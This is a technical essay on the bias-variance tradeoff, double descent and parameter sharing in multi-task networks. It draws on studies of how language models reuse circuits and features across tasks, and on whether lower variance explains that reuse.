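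Domingos measured bias and variance on 30 datasets, training on 100 resampled sets for each and assuming no noise. Variance rose with the depth of decision trees on 26 of the datasets. Even so, trees of unlimited depth had the lowest error on 14 datasets, trees of intermediate depth on 10, and trees with a single split on 6. Boosting, which trains a series of trees that concentrate on earlier mistakes, lowered harmful variance by 3.0 percentage points on average and helpful variance by 0.5, so reducing variance mostly helped on these datasets.

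Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, reached a similar conclusion for classifiers that estimate a probability and choose the class above one half. If the true chance is 0.9, choosing the wrong class raises the error rate from 10 to 90 per cent. The added error is therefore 0.8 times the probability that the estimate falls below one half. Assuming estimates with bell-curve errors, Friedman's formula gives:

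| Average estimate | Standard deviation | Expected squared error of the estimate | Added error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.130 | 25 points |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.093 | 2 points |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.243 | 48 points |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 67 points |

Lower variance reduces the squared error in both pairs of rows. It also nearly eliminates the added classification error when the average estimate is on the right side of one half, despite a bias of 0.3, but increases that error when the average is on the wrong side.

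A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy smoothing. Friedman simulated a nearest-neighbour rule with 12,800 examples and 20 inputs, only one of which mattered. The squared error was lowest with 17 neighbours, while the error rate was lowest, at 1.3 per cent, with 7,953. When one class was three times as common as the other, heavy smoothing pulled many estimates across the threshold. The lowest error rate was then 10.5 per cent, with nine neighbours. Moving the threshold from one half to three quarters reduced the lowest error rate to 1.6 per cent, with 4,400 neighbours.

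Domingos did not find this on real data, where going from one neighbour to 21 raised the bias by 4.9 points on average and lowered the variance by only 0.8. He suggested that for most cases the smoothing had moved the average estimate to the wrong side. His largest number of neighbours was far below those in Friedman's simulation, but his result shows that heavy smoothing cannot be assumed to be safe.

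Pooling cities smooths in the same way. Suppose the agent predicts whether a flat will sell within a month, with 25 sales in each city, and the pooled estimate from many cities is 0.7. In a city with a true chance of 0.6, fitting the city separately predicts the wrong class about 15 per cent of the time, which adds 3 percentage points to the error rate. Pooling removes all 3 points, although it nearly ties with separate fitting on squared error, with a squared bias of 0.01 against a variance of 0.0096. In a city with a true chance of 0.4, separate fitting also adds 3 points, but pooling adds 20, and data from more cities only make the wrong prediction more certain. An agent who cares about accuracy should therefore choose the amount of pooling by checking accuracy on held-out sales in each city, because neither squared error nor cross-entropy shows whether a bias is harmless or crosses the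 threshold.

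## Does the argument hold for networks large enough to fit every task separately?

The case for sharing rests largely on the fact that each coefficient estimated from one task's data alone adds about σ²/n to the variance of that task's predictions. This argument may not hold for large neural networks, for two reasons. First, many of them are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly, yet making them larger still tends to improve their predictions. If every parameter added variance, their predictions should get worse. Second, large networks have room to fit each task separately, so training several tasks in one network need not make them share anything.

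### Variance in wide networks

In 1992, Geman and colleagues attributed a dip in variance in their largest networks to early stopping and incomplete convergence. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, ruled out that explanation by training networks with one hidden layer until long after they got every training example right. For each width, they drew 50 training sets with replacement from an original set and trained a network on each. They didn't use weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, or any other method to prevent overfitting.

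Neal and colleagues found that bias and variance both fell as the hidden layer grew, on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs. The same happened with only 100 training digits, where variance ought to be largest. On 80 points from a noisy sine curve, networks with 15 hidden units learned visibly different curves, while networks with 10,000 learned much more similar ones. The resampled training sets overlap, so the measured variance is too low, but that alone would not make it fall with width. The result for 100 digits is less robust, because the step size was tuned separately for each width, and with one step size for all widths the bias no longer fell steadily.

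To see which kind of variance was falling, they also trained networks from ten random starts on each of ten training sets. The variance from random starts fell with width. The variance between training samples, after averaging over the starts, rose slowly and then levelled off. Of the two, pooling data most directly reduces the variance between training samples. That variance remains in wide networks, so sharing can still reduce it, but beyond a certain size the number of weights no longer indicates by how much.

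Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance in a 34-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They split the 50,000 training images in half at random three times and trained a network on each half, which gave six networks for each width. The widths ran from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Most of the error was bias, so total error fell throughout. Estimates from halves of the data differed by 0.6 per cent for bias and 3 per cent for variance, so the pattern is unlikely to be a measurement error. It also appeared with other architectures, other datasets and cross-entropy loss.

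Falling bias and a variance that rises and then falls can add up to different error curves. When Yang, Yu and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the variance peak grew large enough that test error fell, rose and fell again as the network widened, a pattern known as double descent. Increasing depth instead of width reduced bias and slightly increased variance.

### Why the variance peaks and then falls

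Least squares shows the same pattern and has exact formulas. With more coefficients than examples, many lists of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives its bias and variance for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. If d is large and greater than n, and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients,

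squared bias = (1 − n/d)² ‖β‖²

variance = (n/d)(1 − n/d) ‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n)

The n training inputs span only n of the d directions, so on average the fit recovers a share n/d of the true coefficients and misses the rest. The first term of the variance arises because the directions differ from one training set to the next. The second comes from the noise in the outcomes. With 100 examples, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 4, the results are:

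| Coefficients d | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 100 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 110 | 0.03 | 10.33 | 10.36 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.47 | 3.71 |
| 10,000 | 3.92 | 0.05 | 3.97 |

At d = n, exactly one list of coefficients fits the data, and it has to reproduce all the noise. Nakkiran explains why this hurts prediction so much by considering the last example added. Its input lies almost entirely in directions the earlier examples already cover, with only a small component in the one remaining direction. If that component is 0.1 and the outcome contains a noise of 1, the coefficient in that direction has to be off by 10 to fit the noise.

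Beyond the peak, the model has more features than it needs to fit the data. With a single example and d features of about equal size, the minimum-norm solution has each feature contribute about 1/d of the fit. On a new input these contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the noise in the example adds only about σ²/d to the variance. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes the general effect in the same way. More features allow a fit with smaller coefficients, so the estimator acts as if its penalty were stronger.

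Low variance alone does not make a large model good. In the table the model with 10,000 coefficients has learned almost nothing, since predicting zero every time would give an excess risk of 4. Hastie and colleagues prove that if the features are uncorrelated, equally variable and include everything that matters, the lowest error always occurs with fewer coefficients than examples. They found two ways in which the larger model can win:

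- The smaller model may lack relevant features. Each added feature then also improves the approximation, and the lowest error can lie beyond the peak if the missing part is large enough.
- The features may all be noisy readings of a few underlying quantities, as if everything the agent records about a flat reflected its comfort and its location. Each new reading sharpens the picture of those quantities, and the error can keep falling however many features there are.

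In the second case, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models. In the uncorrelated case, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty has a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every model size. The error can also peak while there are still fewer parameters than examples, as it does in problems constructed in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023).

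### What this does to pooling

Pooling also has a different effect under these formulas. Suppose, in Nakkiran's example of 1,000 coefficients with σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖² = 1, that two cities have identical coefficients and 300 sales each. Separate fitting has a squared bias of 0.49 and a variance of 0.21. One fit to all 600 sales has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.26. Pooling lowers the total from 0.70 to 0.42 by reducing bias, even though variance rises. An overparameterised model makes errors mainly because the data don't cover most directions, and more data cover more of them.

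Near the peak, pooling identical tasks can raise the excess risk. With 495 sales in each city, separate fitting has an excess risk of 0.51. The pooled fit uses 990 sales for 1,000 coefficients, just short of the peak, and its excess risk is 1.00. This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee that data from a task with identical coefficients never raise the expected error, because that guarantee covered only cases with more target examples than inputs. With the best ridge penalty in each case, pooling helps again, lowering the excess risk from 0.51 to 0.10.

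### Which randomness the variance comes from

The measurements did not settle what causes the peak in networks, because the answer depends on how one divides up the variance. Suppose a network's prediction is 10 + ab, where a is 1 or −1 depending on the training set and b is 1 or −1 depending on the random start, each with equal probability. The variance is 1. The prediction averaged over random starts is 10 for every training set, so by the method of Neal and colleagues the training sets contribute 0 and the random starts contribute 1. If one averages over training sets first, the training sets contribute 1 and the random starts contribute 0. Both calculations are correct, but the variance comes from the combination of training set and random start.

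Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, therefore give this interaction its own term. They computed all the terms exactly for a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while only the output layer learns. The bias falls steadily with width. At the width where the network can just fit the data, the interaction term grows without limit, while the variances due to training sets alone and to random starts alone stay finite. The resulting peak occurs even without noise in the labels, though noise makes it worse.

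Some earlier analyses found that the bias itself peaks. They averaged only over label noise and held the inputs and the first layer fixed. Adlam and Pennington show that their "bias" therefore includes several variance terms, among them the interaction. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) and *What causes the test error?* (2020) also split the variance into parts for label noise, sampling and initialisation, but they take the parts in different orders, so their figures for sampling and initialisation are not directly comparable.

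The distinction matters for sharing because different remedies reduce different terms. Averaging five networks from different starts divides the variance due to starts by five. Training each of the five on four independent datasets and averaging all 20 predictors divides the interaction by 20. Either remedy removes the peak.

Some of the variance in wide networks has nothing to do with limited data. Yang, Yu and colleagues analysed a linear network with d inputs, p hidden units and a random first layer that training leaves alone, in the limit of unlimited noiseless data. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the variance for p up to d is nearly

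(p/d)(1 − p/d)

when the penalty is small. It peaks when the layer is half as wide as the input and vanishes when p reaches d. All of this variance comes from the random first layer, so data from other tasks could not reduce it. A curve of total variance against width therefore says little about how much pooling would help.

### Accounts of generalisation from 2026

Linear models with a fixed first layer leave out feature learning, the main thing that networks do. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyse networks whose features change during training. Training moves the vector of a network's outputs on all its training examples easily in some directions and hardly at all in others. They prove that the part of the label noise in directions where training never moves this vector has no effect on any prediction for a new input.

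Noise in the other directions can still do harm, but Litman and Guo show that it accumulates slowly. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the length of training, T. The randomness of small batches pushes them in changing directions, so its effect grows only in proportion to √T. When a network trains repeatedly on the same n examples, the noise in those examples also pushes the weights steadily, but under a stability assumption that push is of order 1/√n. Ten times as many examples cut it by a factor of about three, so by this account too a component that learns from several tasks' data should pick up less noise.

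In one experiment, the theory used the changes in a network's training outputs to calculate the changes in its test predictions. The calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones and a relative error of 16.5 per cent, even though the network's features had changed far too much for the older linear theories to apply. Because the calculation uses quantities from the completed run, it can explain why a network generalised but cannot predict before training how much of the noise will fall into the harmless directions.

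The length of training matters even in the simpler setting of fixed features. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) studies regression on features whose variances fall off as a power law, as they do for natural images and text. The model learns the directions with large variance first. As training continues, the bias falls while the fluctuations around the average solution grow, so the test error can reach a minimum and then rise. The best stopping time depends on how fast the variances fall off and on the penalty. Geman and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks with four hidden units.

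Researchers now broadly agree that the number of parameters is a poor measure of variance in networks this large. Penalties, the length of training and the structure of the inputs determine how many directions the network effectively has to estimate from the data. Each of those directions adds σ²/n to the variance, so an extra parameter that leaves them unchanged adds little.

### A shared layer that shares nothing

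The second doubt concerns sharing itself. Wu and colleagues prove that a shared layer as wide as the number of tasks does not force them to share anything. Their proof covers M linear regression tasks in a network with hard parameter sharing. Training chooses the table U of k shared features and the output weights wₜ to minimise the sum of the tasks' squared errors,

Σₜ ‖Xₜ U wₜ − yₜ‖²

where Xₜ holds the inputs of task t and yₜ its outcomes. The proof takes three steps:

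1. Let θ̂ₜ be the least squares coefficients that task t would get from its own data alone. No other coefficients give task t a lower training error, so no shared network can have a lower total than the sum of these separate minima.
2. If k is at least M, make θ̂₁ the first column of U, θ̂₂ the second, and so on. Let the output weights of task t be 1 for column t and 0 for the others.
3. Then U wₜ equals θ̂ₜ for every task, so the total reaches the lowest possible value, and the separate solutions are an optimum of the shared network.

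For the ten cities, a hidden layer of ten units can therefore reproduce ten separate regressions exactly, so sharing features saves no parameters when k = M.

If each task has enough examples to determine its coefficients, fitting the tasks separately gives a unique solution, and every optimum of the wide network makes the same predictions as that solution. If the tasks have fewer examples than inputs, many solutions fit the data perfectly, some with features shared across tasks and some without. Most large networks are in the second case, so what they share depends on the penalty and on the path that training takes.

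Wu and colleagues conclude that the shared layer should be narrower than the separate models' layers combined, and they extend the result to networks with simple nonlinear units. Their experiments with several kinds of network confirm that the width must be chosen carefully, because a layer that is too narrow makes the tasks interfere. Developers of large networks rarely follow this advice, since width is useful for other reasons.

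### Penalties that favour common features

The proof assumes a loss without a penalty, and ordinary weight decay is enough to change the result. Suppose two tasks have identical coefficients θ with ‖θ‖ = 1. A hidden unit with input weights aθ needs an output weight of 1/a. If each task has its own unit, the squared weights add up to a² + 1/a² per task, which is at least 2, so the total is at least 4. If both tasks use one unit, the sum is a² + 2/a², which is at least 2√2, or about 2.83. Sharing gives a smaller penalty because the input weights are counted only once. For ten identical tasks, the minimum is 20 with separate units and about 6.3 with one shared unit.

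The pressure to share depends on how much the tasks overlap. If the coefficients of the two tasks are perpendicular, the lowest total is 4 with or without a common feature. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the value in Wu and colleagues' constructed example, the lowest total is 3.2. This calculation doesn't depend on width, so the pressure is the same in a network with thousands of spare units as in a narrow one.

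Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning*, work out the effect of a different penalty exactly. Each task keeps its own list of fitted coefficients bₜ, so the model can fit every task separately. Training minimises the sum of the tasks' average training losses plus

(γ₁/2) Σₜ ‖bₜ‖² + (γ₂/2) Σₜ ‖bₜ − b̄‖²

where b̄ is the average of the lists. The first part is ordinary shrinkage towards zero, and the second pulls the tasks towards each other, as partial pooling does. With γ₂ = 0 the tasks are independent. The true coefficients of each task are the sum of a common list and a list of its own, and the learner sees only some of the inputs that affect the outcomes.

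When the number of inputs and the number of examples grow in proportion, training M tasks together becomes equivalent to training on one task with additional penalty terms that depend on how similar the tasks are. With very many tasks, b̄ hardly depends on any one of them, so each task's fit is a ridge regression that shrinks towards the common average instead of towards zero. The average is the better target when the tasks are alike.

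Adding tasks also moves the peak of double descent to larger models and flattens it. When γ₁ is close to zero, the second penalty limits the differences between tasks but not their average. All Mn examples help determine that average, so the critical size is about Mn coefficients instead of n. For ten cities with 100 sales each, that is about 1,000 coefficients, compared with 100 for a single city. Alrashdi and colleagues prove the formula for the error and demonstrate the change in the peak numerically, for squared error and for classification. They assume Gaussian inputs and linear models, so their result applies to the effect of a penalty when the features are given, not to how a network finds its features.

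### Training with an auxiliary task

Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, isolate a gain that comes only from the training dynamics. A network learns a main task and has a second output for an auxiliary task used only during training. Both targets come from a reference network of the same size, so the network can learn the main task perfectly, and the auxiliary task does not change the best solution. Each training step uses a new example with noisy labels for both tasks. The main loss has weight 1 and the auxiliary loss has weight β.

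With a constant step size the weights never settle exactly, because the noise in the labels keeps pushing them around. For a linear network whose output weights are fixed, the remaining error relative to training on the main task alone is, for small steps,

1 − ρ² β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of output weights. The best weight is β = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation. If the two tasks use the features in the same way, this lowers the error by 17 per cent, and at ρ = 0.5 by 4 per cent. Equal weights bring no gain at all, and giving the auxiliary task twice the weight of the main one raises the error by two thirds when ρ = 1.

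At equal weights the auxiliary task brings no gain, even though two noisy labels should be better than one. The task averages out some of the noise, but it also enlarges every step, which adds noise, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the weights have to add up to 1, the steps keep their size. For identical tasks, two weights of one half then cut the error in half, as averaging two independent measurements does.

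Simulations with nonlinear units showed a similar pattern. Equal weights again brought no gain, and the best auxiliary weight was usually 0.41 or less. Some starting points also led to the right solution only when the auxiliary task was present, which Milanesio and colleagues do not fully explain. Their formula assumes an unlimited stream of fresh examples, and the error it describes vanishes as the step size goes to zero. The gain is therefore a reduction in variance, but that variance comes from noisy steps, not from a shortage of data.

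### How gradient training finds common features

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that training can also recover the features the tasks share. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussians. Each task is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends only on the signs of the same k combinations of the inputs, but how the signs determine the answer varies by task. The algorithm updates each task's output layer and then the shared layer.

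This order creates pressure to share. If the output weights start at zero and take one step, they become proportional to the average of label times hidden activity over the task's examples. The prediction for a new input is then large and correct if its hidden activity resembles that of examples with the same label. Improving the shared layer therefore means making the hidden activities of two inputs similar if their labels agree, and dissimilar if they disagree. Two inputs with the same k signs have the same label in every task. Collins and colleagues assume that any two inputs with different signs have the same label in half the tasks, so the pushes toward similar and dissimilar activity cancel. The remaining pressure is to group inputs by the features all the tasks use, regardless of their other features.

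Training on a single task involves no such averaging. It groups the inputs into two classes by that task's answers and removes the other distinctions between them. Collins and colleagues prove that after training on one randomly chosen task, with high probability, learning a new task still requires a number of examples or hidden units that grows with d. After training on enough tasks, the requirement for a new task depends on k but not on d. Baxter's small experiment with binary strings had shown the same contrast.

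With M tasks and n examples of each, the error in the learned features is at most of order

2ᵏ √(d/M) (1 + √(d/n))

up to minor factors. More tasks reduce it without limit, while more examples of the same tasks help only until n is well above d. In a simulation with 32 inputs and three relevant combinations, Collins and colleagues held the total number of examples fixed and divided it among more and more tasks. The learned features still became more accurate, although each task had fewer examples.

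With d = 32 and k = 3, and ignoring constants, the bound drops below 1 only above about 2,000 tasks, and each additional feature quadruples that number. The proof also assumes that the tasks depend on all the features in a balanced way, a strict version of the diversity condition for linear features.

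## Do trained networks reuse components, and is lower variance the reason?

Collins and colleagues proved that gradient training can find the features that many tasks share, but only for small networks and artificial tasks. Studies show that trained language models use many of the same parts for different tasks. There is less evidence that those parts do the same job in each task, and none of the studies tested whether lower variance is the reason they are shared.

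### Five claims about reuse

"Reuse" can mean several things. Wang and colleagues list five claims about a component, such as an expert, that serves several roles. A role is a place or situation in which the network uses the component.

1. The network uses the same weights in several roles.
2. Data from several roles jointly estimate those weights.
3. One function has a low error in all of those roles.
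4. Forcing the network to use the component changes the result in the way that the component's supposed job implies.
5. That effect stays accurate in sequences of steps that are new to the network.

The designer can make the first claim true by building the network that way, but the others need evidence. The bias-variance argument assumes the second claim and gives a reason to expect the third if the roles are similar enough.

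Estimates can share data without sharing coefficients. With partial pooling, each city has its own coefficients, but its estimate also uses data from the other nine cities. The same weights can also perform different operations in different layers if a component's input indicates which layer it is in. For example, one set of weights can double a number in one layer and add 7 to it in another.

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, built a system that reuses components without pooling data across tasks. It learns small circuits for fourteen tasks on family trees and graphs, stores them, and supplies them to later tasks. Training on a later task leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the new data do not improve them. Only one of ten attempts learned the relation "is a sister of", but all ten attempts at "has a sister" succeeded with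 that one stored circuit. The system had to solve the hard step only once, which is a different benefit from lower variance. In all 37 accepted circuits for the main tasks that required reuse, switching off any required component raised the error, but this was guaranteed because the system accepted only circuits that passed this test.

### Right answers from components that do nothing

Suppose a network has to apply one of four operations to a number from 0 to 30 and return the remainder after division by 31. The operations are add 1, add 7, double, and triple then add 5. The network has one expert labelled for each operation and a router that picks among them. When asked to double 3, the router picks the doubling expert and the network returns 6. In every test, the router picks the expert labelled for the requested operation and the network returns the right answer.

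Wang and colleagues show that the experts in such a network may contribute nothing. They construct one network in which a shared path, taken by every input, computes the whole answer and each expert adds zero. In a second network, the shared path adds zero and each expert performs the operation it is labeled with. The two networks always choose the same experts and give the same answers, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart.

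An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by overriding the router. If the request is to double 3 but the experimenter forces the "add 1" expert, the first network still returns 6, while the second returns 4. With K operations that always give different results, the first network's output matches a randomly forced operation 1/K of the time. The four operations here sometimes give the same result (adding 1 and doubling both turn 1 into 2), so the first network's rate is about 27 per cent over all 31 numbers, compared with 100 per cent for the second.

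Forcing a component also has limits as a test, because the experimenter has to predict its effect from some summary of the network's state. Suppose two situations have the same summary, but forcing the same expert gives 6 in one and 10 in the other. A prediction based on the summary must be the same for both, so it is off by at least 2 in one of them. The expert might still behave consistently, but in a way that depends on information the summary leaves out.

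### What six tasks have in common

A circuit is a small set of a trained network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights, using six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones.

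For each task they took 1,000 questions and paired each with an altered version that had a different answer. They scored each part of the network by multiplying how much its activity changed between the two versions by how sensitive the right answer's probability was to that activity. For each question they kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of parts. The task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of the questions. They then set the output of those parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new questions.

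They did this with parts of two sizes. The larger parts were whole feed-forward blocks and attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step. The models have 234 to 1,188 of these. The smaller parts were the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, and the models have 229,376 to 350,208 of those.

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a question's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
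| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Removing the addition circuit, meaning the heads and blocks that matter for addition, harms performance on the science questions about as much as removing the science questions' own circuit. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 parts, made up of three attention heads and 14 feed-forward blocks, or half of the model's feed-forward blocks. One of the shared heads directs 76 per cent of its attention to the marker that opens the text, whatever the task. Another directs 74 per cent to the prompt, concentrating on the digits in additions and on the names in the sentences with two people.

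Different tasks share few neurons. In every model, the circuits for any two tasks shared at most 19 per cent of their combined neurons, except those for the two sets of science questions, which shared 35 to 56 per cent.

These results show that the six tasks depend on many of the same blocks, but not that the blocks do the same thing in each task. A block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, and different tasks could use different ones. The low overlap between tasks is weak evidence for this, because the method also finds mostly different neurons for two questions of the same task. The 29-point gap is stronger evidence, since it shows that the few neurons that do recur within a task matter mainly for that task. Addition also has some specialised heads and blocks. Removing the parts of its circuit that were not in another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25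 per cent on the other tasks.

The choice of scoring method affects the circuits more than the choice of task. With one method, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent of their heads and blocks on average, while the circuits found for the same task with two different methods shared only 23 per cent. The contrast between blocks and neurons still appeared with both methods.

Recurring parts are not always the important ones. Li and Subramani also studied features in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. Features are patterns of activity that an auxiliary network separates out, and they often correspond to a recognisable concept. For the sentences with two names, removing the 256 features that recurred across questions left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the top 10 per cent of features for each question cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and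 Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from question to question.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can also share few parts and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the inputs. The network reads five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, and then has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a fifth condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They extracted 75 circuits, using five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and three fresh draws of words per condition.

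The parts in these circuits are connections between heads and blocks. The algorithm removes a connection if replacing its signal with the signal from a scrambled sequence barely changes the output. The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger, but connections found for one band also helped in the others. A core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Circuits from repeated draws within one band also differed, though they computed the same thing. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent sets of connections.

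To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small Transformers on a task in which one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised pair. On this task the tests found circuits that differed in both structure and function. On the copying task, the tests could have missed very small differences between the bands.

This is better evidence for the third and fourth claims than overlap alone, because Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activity between frequency bands and found it interchangeable. The result fits the variance argument, since each rare word appears in few training examples and a shared mechanism lets the network learn copying from frequent words. But copying is the same operation for every word, which is another reason to expect a single mechanism.

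### Features common to several languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar test across languages. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and opposites activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it found may be artifacts of its tools.

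Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used highly similar features across languages but decoded them in language-specific ways. Performance still favours the language that dominates the training data. In the linear model of shared features, each language's output layer has to be estimated from that language's own text, which may explain the difference. This is only an analogy, because the study did not measure variance.

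### Four explanations

The observed sharing has at least four possible explanations. Several may be true at once, but they lead to different expectations:

- If sharing arises because pooled data lower variance, it should be strongest between similar tasks with little data each, and weaken as each task gets more data.
- If networks share because they are too narrow to keep tasks apart, sharing should fall as they get wider.
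- If the common parts are generic machinery that any text requires, unrelated tasks should have about as many parts in common as related ones, whatever the width or the amount of data.
- If training finds shared solutions first and specialises later, sharing should be highest early in training.

Unlike the other explanations, lower variance doesn't by itself explain why a network would share components. Variance is defined across training sets, but training reduces the error on only one. Lower variance can therefore make sharing useful without causing it. Something else has to connect the two, such as a developer who keeps the designs with the lowest test error, or weight decay, which favours common features whether or not they reduce variance. The experiments by Jaggi and by Huang and colleagues, which shared experts across layers, also give the variance explanation little support.

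Limited width could explain why tasks overlap in blocks but hardly at all in neurons. A network with more features than dimensions has to put features for different tasks into the same block. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models might have room for a separate, stable circuit for each task. In Anthropic's comparison, however, the larger model shared more of its features. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because models of different sizes usually differ in their training too, and it counts shared concepts, not shared blocks. A small model may have too few features to represent many abstract concepts.

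The evidence for generic machinery is the most direct. Addition and science questions have little in common, yet they depend on many of the same blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks store facts, turn words into a useful internal form and keep track of positions. Generic machinery probably doesn't account for all the overlap, because the overlap was highest between the two sets of science questions, at 76 to 96 per cent of their heads and blocks. However, their shared multiple-choice format could explain that. Generic machinery is also compatible with the first explanation, since data from all tasks train the generic blocks and so may reduce their variance.

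How reuse changes during training is the hardest to judge. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, over about 4 trillion tokens of training. They measured the share of each question's circuit made up of parts that appeared for at least 95 per cent of the task's questions. This share was 44 to 67 per cent in the first 32 billion tokens, and between 0 and 26 per cent from about 400 billion tokens until the final phase. The decline fits the idea that shared solutions come first, but the study measured reuse between questions of the same task, not between tasks. The model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was also close to chance for most of that time, so the early circuits may consist mainly of generic parts, with specialised ones forming as the model learns the tasks.

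### Measuring variance and sharing together

None of these studies measured both variance and sharing in a trained network. The circuit studies examined models trained once on one dataset, so they could not observe how predictions vary between training sets. Makou and colleagues made three draws per condition, but these changed the words used to find the circuits, and the models stayed the same.

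Wang and colleagues came closest, in an experiment on the features of a small Transformer. They trained it briefly on chains of the four operations, froze it, and took the inputs to the feed-forward step in its second layer. They then used noisy measurements to estimate a function of these inputs for each of eight artificial roles, fitting the roles either separately or with one pooled function. They repeated this 128 times with fresh noise. The table shows the excess risk of the pooled fit divided by that of the separate fits. Differences are "moderate" when the sharing bias B was half the variance that pooling removes at 256 measurements, and "large" when it was twice that variance.

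| Measurements per role | Identical roles | Moderate differences | Large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.233 | 0.557 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.550 | 1.826 |
| 1,024 | 0.126 | 1.864 | 7.081 |

When the roles are identical, pooling eight of them cuts the excess risk to an eighth at every sample size. When the roles differ moderately, pooling stops helping at 512 measurements per role, and when they differ greatly, it stops helping at 128. The results match the theory closely, although the features are strongly correlated and very far from the orthonormal design. They also held up on features from two networks trained for much longer.

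The experiment shows that the variance argument works on the features of a real network. It cannot show why networks share components, because the experimenters chose the roles and imposed the pooling. A direct test would train many networks on fresh samples, at several widths and several amounts of data per task, without forcing them to share components or keep them separate. The experimenter would measure sharing by exchanging components between tasks within each network, and would also measure how much each task's predictions vary across networks. If lower variance is the reason for sharing, sharing should fade near the amount of data at which separate fitting becomes better. If sharing persists well beyond that point, one of the other explanations must account for it.
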